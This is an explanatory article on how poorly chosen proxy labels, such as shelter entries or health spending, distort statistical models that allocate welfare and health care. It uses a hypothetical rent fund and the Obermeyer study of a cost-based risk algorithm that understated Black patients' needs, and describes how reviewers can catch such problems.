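# Poorly Chosen Proxies in Models That Allocate Welfare, and How Human Reviewers Can Catch Them

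## How models help decide who gets public support

Public bodies in many countries use statistical models to help decide who receives cash, housing, care or job training, and whose claims officials should check. Such a model uses facts an agency already holds about a person to estimate something the agency does not know, such as how likely the person is to become homeless within a year. Officials then act on the estimate, on its own or alongside other information. However, a model can only learn to predict events that someone has recorded. A shelter keeps a register of who slept there, but no agency has a list of everyone who was about to lose a home. If the designers train the model on the register, it may become very good at predicting shelter stays, which are not quite what the programme exists to prevent.

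### Why agencies have to choose

Many programmes lack the places or money to serve everyone who is eligible. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports an estimate that about one in four eligible US households receives federal rental assistance. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, in *Funding Limitations Create Widespread Unmet Need for Rental Assistance*, counts over 16 million low-income households without it. Families who received a voucher had waited nearly two and a half years on average, and others live where the waiting list has closed. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (2026) points out that rents rise every year, so a flat budget serves fewer households over time.

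The gap can be wider in poorer countries. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book by Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022), gives older figures for Ethiopia, where 34 percent of people were poor and social assistance covered 8 percent of the population. With coverage that low, some poor people go without however well officials choose, and every place given to a better-off person is one a poor person could have had. Where the budget could cover all the poor, removing a better-off recipient saves money but does not bring in a poor family that never got through the application process.

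Agencies that don't use a model usually decide who gets support through a mixture of policy, priority categories and staff discretion, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They cite research on housing vouchers in which the categories reflected old ideas about the "deserving poor", ties to the local community and health needs, with no formal statement of what the vouchers were supposed to achieve. A fair evaluation would compare a model with arrangements like these.

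### Four jobs for a model

Models rank people for scarce help, set a level of support, estimate who is eligible, and pick out claims to investigate.

Ranking suits a programme with a fixed number of places. Staff work down the list until the places run out. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes this as helping the k top-ranked individuals, where limits on staff and money determine k. In Los Angeles, for example, researchers and the local government use predictions to reach residents at the highest risk of first-time homelessness, according to the OECD's *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (2025).

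Other programmes accept everyone who qualifies but give some people more than others. The agency divides the model's output into bands, and a person's band determines their hours of care or type of service. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), a paper on allocating help across neighbourhoods, mentions both rankings and categories such as high or low risk. Korea's compensation service for injured workers calculates a vulnerability index and suggests a rehabilitation plan.

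Eligibility can depend on a fact the agency cannot easily check, such as the income of a family that lives on casual work. A model can estimate it from information officials do have. Peru's household targeting system turns administrative data into poverty classifications that help determine who qualifies. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises a study of this system by Cordella and Gualdi, who argue that such systems can also change how a government defines a social problem.

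When a model picks claims to check, a high score leads to an inquiry instead of help. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review. Staff check whether the selected claims are accurate and make all the decisions. In October, the department told Parliament in a written answer that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The distinction matters because a payment can be wrong without fraud. The official error rate for US food assistance, 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, covers both underpayments and overpayments, and most of the errors are unintentional, according to Blake in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

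In mid-2025 the OECD found that social protection agencies in its member countries mostly used AI for chatbots, office work and detecting error and fraud. Their use of prediction to direct help to people was still limited and often at the trial stage. Employment services have gone further. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* reports that half of those in OECD countries use AI, mainly to match people with vacancies but also to identify jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment.

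### One application, from the records to the screen

A hypothetical city sets up a fund to pay off rent arrears. In the first year, 2,000 households apply, and there is money for 200. The fund exists to stop people losing their homes, so the city wants to know which applicants are likely to lose theirs. This is the *intended target*, which is what the people running a programme want to know about a person, whether or not anyone can record it.

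The city cannot look it up. What it has is five years of housing-office files on tenants in arrears, and the register of the city shelter. The team building the model goes through the old files and marks each household 1 if it entered the shelter within twelve months and 0 if it did not. That mark is the *recorded outcome*, also called the *label*: the variable in the data that the model learns to predict. Since it takes the place of the intended target, it is a *proxy*. Designers commonly make this substitution when they cannot easily observe what they want to predict, as *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains. (Writers on discrimination also use "proxy" for an input, such as a postcode, that stands in for race or sex. That is a separate problem.)

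The facts that go into the model are its *features*: months of arrears, number of addresses in five years, household size, recent benefit payments. During training, a program adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions for the old files come as close as possible to the ones and zeros.

Ruth Ames applies. She is 43, has two children, owes three months' rent and has moved twice in five years. The model gives her a *risk score* of 0.22. A risk score is the model's prediction for one household, and the city will use hers to place her in the ranking. Taken at face value, the score means that about 22 of every 100 past households with records like hers entered the shelter within a year.

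Before relying on the scores, the city checks their *calibration*, which means checking whether people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. If 22 in 100 lone parents with Ruth's score had gone to the shelter, but 35 in 100 single men with that score, the score would understate the men's risk and place them too low on the list. The city finds no such difference and approves the model. But the check uses the shelter register to measure outcomes. A mother who lost her home and took her children to sleep on her sister's floor still counts as a 0, and the check cannot detect the error because it treats that 0 as her true outcome.

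The *threshold* is the score at which a person's treatment changes. The city could fix it in advance, for example by helping every household that scores above 0.40, and pay whatever that costs. But it has money for only 200 households, so it ranks the applicants by score and uses the 200th household's score as the threshold, which is 0.26 this year. Ruth ranks 263rd and misses out, although the same file might have got her the money in a year with fewer households in deep trouble.

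The caseworker opens the application and sees a name, an amber bar, the number 0.22 and the words "below priority line", with a short list of the features that raised the score. Nothing on the screen indicates that 0.22 is the probability of entering a shelter rather than of losing a home.

### Counting the mistakes

An agency can go wrong in two directions. An *exclusion error* leaves out someone who should get help, and an *inclusion error* gives help to someone outside the intended group. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 households are heading for the loss of their homes. Without help 160 of them would enter the shelter, and 140 would squeeze in with relatives or friends. The model's ranking produces this result:

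| Without help, the household would | Helped | Not helped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter the shelter | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| move in with relatives or friends | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| keep its home | 80 | 1,620 | 1,700 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The fund misses 180 of the 300 households it was meant for, an exclusion error of 60 percent. Of the 200 it helps, 80 were in no danger, an inclusion error of 40 percent. Exclusion error is a share of eligible households, while inclusion error is a share of recipients. The two rates are equal when there are as many places as eligible people. Kidd (2013), in *Targeting in social protection*, uses an example with 20 eligible people and 20 places. Half the places go to the wrong people, so both errors are 50 percent.

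Some of the city's exclusion error comes from a shortage of places. With 200 places for 300 households, a perfect ranking would still leave out 100. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) uses α for the share of the population that an agency can reach and β for the share it is trying to find. When α is no larger than β, perfect prediction finds α/β of the group, which here is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. The two shares often differ in practice. An agency looking for the poorest 5 percent may have the staff to screen only 1 percent, or may choose to screen 10 percent because it knows its predictions are rough.

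Their mathematics can also help decide how to spend money. If a model explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variation in outcomes and α is no larger than β, a small increase in capacity finds at least as many more of the worst-off as an equally small increase in the share of variation explained. This comparison leaves out the cost of each. The result depends on simplifying assumptions about how outcomes and errors are distributed, but records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed much the same pattern. The result also assumes that the outcome is the right one to measure. In the city, anyone who checked the model against the shelter register would find that it missed 50 of 160 households, an exclusion error of 31 percent, and would have no reason to suspect that the true figure was nearly double.

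Grosh and colleagues instead criticize error rates for treating all mistakes as equal. Confusing a household at the 19th percentile of income with one at the 21st counts as much as confusing one at the 5th with one at the 60th, though the second mistake does far more harm.

### Written rules and trained models

An official could have ranked the same households without training data. She might draw up a points table, with ten points for each month of arrears, fifteen for a child under five and twenty for an eviction notice. With a fixed rule like this, people choose both the features and the weights, and the same answers always give the same total. Catalonia uses predefined rules to check who is entitled to a protected energy supply, and OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* says one advantage is that the people affected can understand and challenge the result. With a trained model,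 people choose the features and the label, and the computer calculates the weights from past cases.

A points table and a trained model can both rest on a bad proxy. If the official wrote her table with last winter's shelter residents in mind, the shelter register shapes her points much as it shapes the model's weights, and a family that will end up sleeping on a relative's floor instead of in a shelter scores low either way. Anyone can read her table and ask why an eviction notice is worth twenty points. A trained model's weights follow from its label, so people have to question the label, which may take up only one line of a technical document.

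### Target review and case review

People can examine such a system at two stages. *Target review* happens before deployment, when reviewers check what the model predicts and whether predicting it serves the programme's goal. In the city, they would ask what a 1 in the training data means and which households lost a home but were labelled 0. *Case review* happens while the system is in use, when a caseworker examines one person's result.

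A caseworker can learn things about Ruth that no model had, such as that her landlord has already gone to court. The caseworker may also have the power of *override*, which lets her replace the system's result in a single case. But when the budget is fixed, moving Ruth above the line pushes out the household in 200th place. Ruth's file also doesn't show that the ranking has passed over 130 of the 140 households in the table's second row, and each of those looks like an ordinary low score when viewed alone. Caseworkers may not give such scores much attention either. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers disregarded the middle of the range and attended to the extremes.

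In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they built their prediction targets from whatever data they had. The data scientists weighed validity against practical concerns such as simplicity and cost, and sometimes swapped one outcome for another because the first was too hard to predict. The paper also notes that software toolkits made to help them are often used only after the target is fixed. People who review targets could see this pattern if they were asked before the target was settled.

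The city would not discover the problem by running the fund as usual. The developers test the model against the shelter register, and it does well. Fewer of the families at the top of the list turn up at the shelter that winter, and none of the figures that reach the council include the families staying with relatives. Liu and colleagues observe that systems already in use sometimes fail to improve people's lives even though their models predicted accurately on the training data.

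## When a recorded outcome misstates the goal

In the city's data, the mother who took her children to her sister's floor has the label 0, although she should count as a 1. For any person, the relationship is:

recorded outcome = intended target + error

In symbols, R = T + e. The mother's R is 0 and her T is 1, so e is −1. If the outcome is an amount, such as yearly income, e is how much too high or too low the record is.

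In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) introduce this equation with the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each reading is the true height plus some error. If the errors average to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their heights, men more often and by a larger amount, so collecting more profiles would not correct either group's average.

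### Random error and error that follows a group

A trained model estimates the average recorded outcome of people who share the same features. By the equation above, this is their average intended target plus their average error. When the error is unrelated to the features, its average is the same for everyone, so it shifts every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. Random error still makes outcomes for similar people vary more, so the designers need more records to find a pattern, and the model does worse in tests.

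When the label is yes or no, missing records can change who gets help even if they don't change the ranking. Suppose the shelter's night staff forget to register 30 percent of stays, regardless of who the family is. A household with a true risk of 0.50 gets a score of 0.35, and one with a true risk of 0.20 gets 0.14. The order is the same, so a city with 200 places would help the same households. But a city that helped everyone who scored above 0.40 would miss households whose true risk was between 0.40 and about 0.57.

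In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider random error in labels a smaller threat than error that varies with people's characteristics. To see why, suppose a health agency offers home support to people with high care needs. Need runs from 1 to 10, but the agency can't observe it, so it trains a model to predict each person's health spending over a year and offers support to anyone with a prediction of at least $5,000. Groups A and B have equal needs, but people in group B live further from clinics and go less often. Each unit of need produces $1,000 of spending in group A and $700 in group B.

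| Need | Spending in group A | Spending in group B | Who gets support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4,000 | $2,800 | neither |
| 5 | $5,000 | $3,500 | A only |
| 6 | $6,000 | $4,200 | A only |
| 7 | $7,000 | $4,900 | A only |
| 8 | $8,000 | $5,600 | both |

A person in group A gets support at a need of 5, while someone in group B has to reach about 7.1, which is 5,000 divided by 700. Yet the model predicts spending perfectly for both groups. It also passes a calibration check, because people with a score of $5,000 later spend $5,000 in both groups.

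To apply the equation, the agency has to express need in dollars. At $1,000 a unit, the error is zero for everyone in group A and −$300 per unit of need in group B, so it is largest for the people in group B who need the most help. If each group has 100 people at every level of need, the agency admits 600 people from group A and 300 from group B when it uses the threshold. If the same 900 places went to the people with the greatest need, each group would get 450, so the error moves 150 places from group B to group A.

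*Label bias* occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the intended target varies systematically between groups. Jacobs and Wallach note that an algorithm US health systems used to choose patients for extra care had this bias.

### Whether a measure captures the concept

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social class. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach apply the idea to algorithms and distinguish it from reliability, which means getting similar results when nothing relevant has changed.

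Universal Credit is an example of poor reliability. The system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month period that began when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would lose benefit as a result. The developers could have found the problem by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income changed.

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. *Face validity* means that the results look plausible, and the shelter register has it, since people who enter a shelter have usually lost their homes. *Content validity* requires a measure to cover the whole concept and nothing else, and the register lacks it because it omits families who stay with relatives. Content validity also covers disagreement about the concept itself. Some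 councillors may not regard a family sleeping on a relative's floor as homeless, so the city would have to state its definition of homelessness before anyone could judge the label.

*Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same concept, such as a school census of pupils without a permanent address. *Discriminant validity* concerns whether the measure has also picked up some other concept. *Predictive validity* means that the measure is related to outside facts it ought to predict, perhaps children changing schools mid-year. *Hypothesis validity* is similar, and means that the measure supports well-founded beliefs about the concept. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure.

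None of these has a pass mark, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree. They also warn that agreement between two measures can be misleading. Scores that predict arrests tend to agree with each other, even though they all miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Similarly, the city would learn little by comparing its model with another city's if both models used shelter registers.

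### How teams settle on a target

Each step towards a poor label can seem reasonable at the time, even if the label may later look like an obvious mistake. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a case from six months of fieldwork, during which one of them worked as a data scientist at a large US internet company. A subsidiary collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads.

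The staff agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer would be able to finance, but few dealers reported whom they had financed. Credit scores seemed the next best measure, but the company had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of a loan, so the task became classifying people as above or below 500. Many of the records were in the range 476 to 525, which spans that cutoff. The best model did little better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

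The choice of label would have affected the borrowers. If the model had predicted each dealer's decisions, a person with a score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had lent to similar people before. With the cut-off at 500, that person might not have reached any dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that predicting dealers' decisions was better, because that version would also have copied any prejudice in those dealers' past decisions. They report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version, and that available data, cost and what the model could predict had far more influence on the choice.

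This was one commercial project, although the researchers saw similar behaviour in several others. Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues with data scientists in education and healthcare suggest that the pattern is wider. Several interviewees had a firm minimum for predictive performance, such as 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but were flexible about validity. One, who was modelling complications of diabetes, switched the target from heart disease to kidney disease to get better predictions. The definition of kidney disease overlapped with the features, so part of the improvement may have come from predicting information already in those features. The interviewee accepted this in a project meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

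### Five sources of error

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues use the term *target variable bias* for systematic differences between what decision-makers care about and what the label records, and they identify five sources of it.

*Measurement error* occurs when the label records something other than the intended target, as the shelter register does. It can affect any prediction. The other four problems matter only when the decision can influence the outcome or determine whether anyone observes it.

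*Intervention effects*, also called decision dependency, arise because past help changed the outcomes in the data. If the city paid off a family's arrears last year and the family kept its home, the label is 0, and the model learns that similar families are safe.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision. For example, a child welfare agency may learn whether an investigation leads to foster care only for the reports it investigates, not for those it closes at once. One data scientist in the interviews abandoned a model of coeliac disease for a related reason. Only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, but the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone.

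*Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so that some groups are scarce in the outcome data. If an employment office has mostly sent people under 30 on a training course, it has little data on how people over 50 would do, and its predictions for them may be poor.

*Confounding* occurs when something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. Perhaps the adviser gave course places to jobseekers who sounded keen on the telephone. Keen people also tend to find work more easily. Because keenness isn't recorded in the files, the course will appear more effective than it was, and standard statistical methods cannot fully correct for this.

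Several of these problems can affect the same label. A family's shelter record could be wrong because the family went to stay with relatives, because the city had already helped them, or for both reasons.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, adding a feature can make a model's predictions of the true outcome less accurate. Designers often include every feature they have, expecting useful ones to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm.

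Suppose that groups A and B in the home-support programme are the same size, and that the files contain a count of health conditions that happens to match need exactly, though nobody at the agency knows this. A model that uses only the count predicts spending of $850 per condition, the average of the two groups, so people in both groups cross the $5,000 threshold at a need of about 5.9. Then the designers add each person's home district, and everyone in group B lives in the same one. The model now predicts spending perfectly, but the two groups cross the threshold at different levels of need, 5 and 7.1. Every accuracy figure the agency can calculate has improved, but the choice of people has become worse.

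For the general case, compare a smaller model with a larger one that has an extra feature, both trained on the recorded outcome R. Let G be the improvement in predicting R, measured as the fall in mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. Let C be the average covariance between the larger model's score and the intended target T, among people who are identical on the original features. Covariance is positive when higher scores go with higher values of T and negative when they go with lower ones. The theorem then gives:

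change in mean squared error for T = G − 2C

A positive result means the larger model is worse at predicting the intended target. Since G is never negative, this happens whenever C is zero or negative and the two models give different scores. In the home-support example, C is zero because people with the same number of conditions have the same need wherever they live.

For a single feature that enters the model linearly, the condition is simpler. The designers should leave the feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is uncorrelated with T or its correlation with T has the opposite sign from its correlation with R. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even if C is slightly positive, the larger model does worse as long as G is greater than 2C.

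The paper illustrates this with policing. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where it takes fewer offences to build up such a record. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime, that person has probably offended less and is less likely to offend in future. They are still more likely to be arrested again soon, because their neighbourhood is more heavily policed. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore be correct to give them a higher risk of arrest. But anyone who reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that they are more dangerous than the other person.

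Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a US county. They had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it, and which model did better depended on what they assumed about neighbourhood and crime. A test on health data was more informative because the data included later illness. The larger model predicted future spending from 150 features, including past spending and demographic details, while the smaller one used 128 features about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. The records were synthetic but designed to resemble those of real patients.

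When the error is random and independent of the features, extra information does not worsen predictions of the intended target, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove, so the theorem is not a general argument for small models. It is also difficult to apply, because designers need to know how a feature is related to T, which they usually haven't recorded. They have to rely on assumptions or collect T for a small sample. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, point out that the theorem gives no method for choosing which features to drop. They suggest using only features that experts have defined as relevant to the goal. In a test on applications to a master's programme, with artificial bias added to the admissions scores, this reduced the disparity between men and women and produced a better-qualified group of students.

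### Similar problems with different causes

Unrepresentative data leaves out some of the people an agency will use the model on. If group B hardly appeared in the home-support records, the model might predict that group's spending badly, and the agency could fix this by collecting more records from group B. In the example, however, the records include everyone in both groups, and the spending figures are correct.

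A label can disadvantage a group even when no input reveals race or sex. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, this definition counts against them even when they do better in other respects.

The two problems can combine. Isley and colleagues left the gender field out of their admissions model, but a model could still identify applicants' gender almost perfectly from the text of their documents. The bias in the scores reached the predictions through these traces of gender. In the home-support example, district carries the bias in the same way, and removing it helps. Removing it would not help if the files held past spending instead of a count of conditions, because past spending already reflects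 group B's fewer visits. A difference between groups does not prove that the label caused it. When Isley and colleagues trained a model on the original scores, which they treated as correct, it was slightly biased against men, possibly because it lacked some relevant feature correlated with gender.

*Goodhart's law* describes how a measure degrades once it is used to steer people. It is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces to Strathern in 1997. ("Target" here means a goal that people try to reach.) Jacobs and Wallach recount that when US school districts judged teachers by changes in test scores, some teachers began teaching to the test. Families in the city could similarly start spending a night in the shelter if they heard that it improved their chances of help. But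 the register left out families staying with relatives even before the model existed, and a reviewer could discover that from old cases.

Some writers use the name more broadly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, including a "regressional" one that requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. In that sense the law applies to almost every proxy. Some people score highest on an imperfect measure because of error, so top scorers on average do less well on the goal than their scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this effect is very weak when errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, a few enormous billing mistakes could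 top a list ranked by recorded spending.

### Why more data and higher accuracy do not help

With only a few records, the home-support model might not detect that group B spends less per unit of need, and would treat the groups roughly alike. With a million records, it would learn the $700 figure very precisely. More data makes the model's estimate of the recorded outcome less uncertain, but doesn't change the gap between that outcome and the intended target.

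*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1990s model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a low risk because doctors had treated them aggressively and more of them survived. The hospitals had counted the deaths correctly, but doctors deciding whom to admit wanted to know who would be in danger if everyone received the same care. In a summary of the paper, Tal adds that this bias tends to grow as data quality improves, because the pattern in the data is real.

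Accuracy figures don't show the gap either, since the test labels come from the same source. Passi and Barocas observe that if the training and test labels are wrong in the same way, there is no way to tell when the model is making mistakes. Research on how people work with predictive models often has the same limitation. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 such experiments for *Ground(less) Truth*, and 66 treated the label as identical to the intended target.

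The same paper recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which people imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. In the city, such a model would identify all 160 households that would enter the shelter. The remaining 1,840 would all score zero, including the 140 that would move in with relatives. If the city drew lots among them for its last 40 places, about three of those 140 would get help. The fund would miss about 137 of the 300 households it was meant for, or 46 percent, even though the model predicted the register without error.

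## Health spending used to measure health need

Hospitals across the United States have chosen patients for extra care in much the same way as the imaginary home-support programme in the last section. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the commercial models these hospitals use. By industry estimates, health systems apply models of this type to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can seldom examine one closely, but this team had the model's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' medical records.

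The hospital in the study ran a "high-risk care management" programme for people with complex health problems. Patients who joined got help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The study covered 2013 to 2015 and compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. All had health insurance. Each record described one patient in one year, and 11.9 percent of the records were for Black patients.

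The model predicted a patient's total medical spending in the current year as a proxy for their need for care. It used insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital sent their doctor some background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from joining.

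### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6 percent for blood pressure and 30 percent for blood sugar.

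Spending hardly differed between Black and White patients with similar scores. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Like the model in the home-support example, this one was well calibrated for spending but not calibrated for illness.

Both results are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

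The paper suggests several reasons for this but does not measure how much each contributes. Insured patients may still lack transport, child care or time off work. Trust may also matter. In an earlier trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

Simple comparisons between the groups would not have revealed the problem. Black patients' care cost more on average than White patients' care, $8,442 against $7,540, because they had more illness. Black patients also made up 11.9 percent of the records but 17.7 percent of the patients above the automatic threshold. A reviewer who saw only those two percentages might have concluded that the programme favoured Black patients.

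In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) warn against judging a model by how often it selects each group, since groups can differ in need. They reviewed seven disputed health algorithms and argue that some popular remedies for unfairness would harm patients of every race. But they accept the finding about this model, because it shows that people with the same score differed in how ill they were.

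### From 17.7 to 46.5 percent

To estimate how many places the error affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a hospital in which Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. They replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the next pair were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would go to sicker Black patients instead of White patients.

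The 46.5 percent figure is the proportion of people above the threshold who would be Black. The paper's abstract describes the change as a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", and news reports such as Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* repeated the phrase. This wording sounds as if nearly half of all Black patients would get help.

A better model is unlikely to produce this figure, because the simulation used the conditions patients actually had that year, while a model in use has to predict them.

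### Training on other labels

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their label, and none used race. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

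The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all spending and illness in the test data.

| Label | Total spending | Avoidable spending | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
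| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Using chronic conditions instead of total spending to measure health need nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group also accounted for about 40 percent more of the chronic illness. Its share of spending fell from 16.5 percent to 12.1 percent, which is a modest loss for a programme meant to help sick people, though it might be a problem for an insurer trying to forecast its bills.

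The avoidable-spending model falls between the other two on race, and the hospital's figures suggest that this is because Black and White patients used different kinds of care. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, but nearly twice as many emergency visits and more hospital stays. Total spending includes routine care, which Black patients got less of, while avoidable spending leaves most of that care out and includes the emergency visits and hospital stays that can follow when people go without it.

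### What the doctors changed

Enrolment in the programme depended largely on how doctors responded to the score, and also on administrative rules, such as whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3 percent of the records, so many people above the automatic threshold never joined. To see what difference the doctors' responses and these rules made, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the real enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

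| How patients were chosen | Black patients among those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted spending | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The random draw ignored race and health, and took the same proportion of patients from each percentile of the score as the hospital did. The Black share of the patients who actually enrolled was only 0.9 percentage points higher than in the random draw. Chance could easily account for that difference (P = 0.83), so Obermeyer and colleagues may be overstating the doctors' effect when they conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. The enrolled patients also accounted for no more of the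 hospital's chronic illness than the randomly drawn patients did.

These figures describe the whole enrolment process, so they cannot isolate the doctors' judgement. A doctor may have recommended a very sick patient who then did not meet an administrative requirement. The researchers could not observe all such factors.

The doctors had room to choose better without any change to the scores. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, 26.9 percent of those enrolled would have been Black. That is about four fifths of the way from the random draw to a ranking based wholly on health. But the health predictions came from the researchers' experimental model, which the doctors did not have.

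### Is spending a reasonable target?

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there were reasons to choose spending. The programme existed partly to reduce costs, and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most from it. Spending was also the normal choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar models. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost also summarises many health needs in one number and is available in many datasets without any cleaning.

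The paper does not name the model's maker, but press reports identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In a statement that Morse quotes, Optum welcomed the researchers' confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost". It called their conclusions misleading because, it said, hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. There is little sign in this hospital's enrolment figures that the other information made up for the score's flaws.

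If a hospital only wants to forecast its bills, Optum's defence is sound, and the model has no racial bias to correct. The defence is weaker if the hospital wants to save money. Care management tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home, and any savings come mainly from preventing emergencies, so avoidable spending is closer to the goal than total spending. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable spending found 21.5 percent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the model trained on total spending and 18.2 percent for the one trained on chronic conditions. If the programme can prevent these emergencies, even a hospital that cared only about money would have had reason to change the label from total to avoidable spending, and the change would have brought in more Black patients.

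The defence also assumes that hospitals know what they are buying. Optum's product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertises the tool as a way to identify people "who will benefit most" from health programmes. Doctors who had seen only that description might not realise that a very sick patient could get a low score because of low spending. Obermeyer (2024) argued in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his evidence to a US Senate committee, that developers who predict costs should not be able to claim that they predict "health needs", and said that many still did.

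### Do records of illness have the same problem?

A count of chronic conditions also depends on access to care, since a person who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on file. If Black patients were more likely to have undiagnosed illness, the real gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded one (4.8 conditions versus 3.8), and the researchers' count understated the bias.

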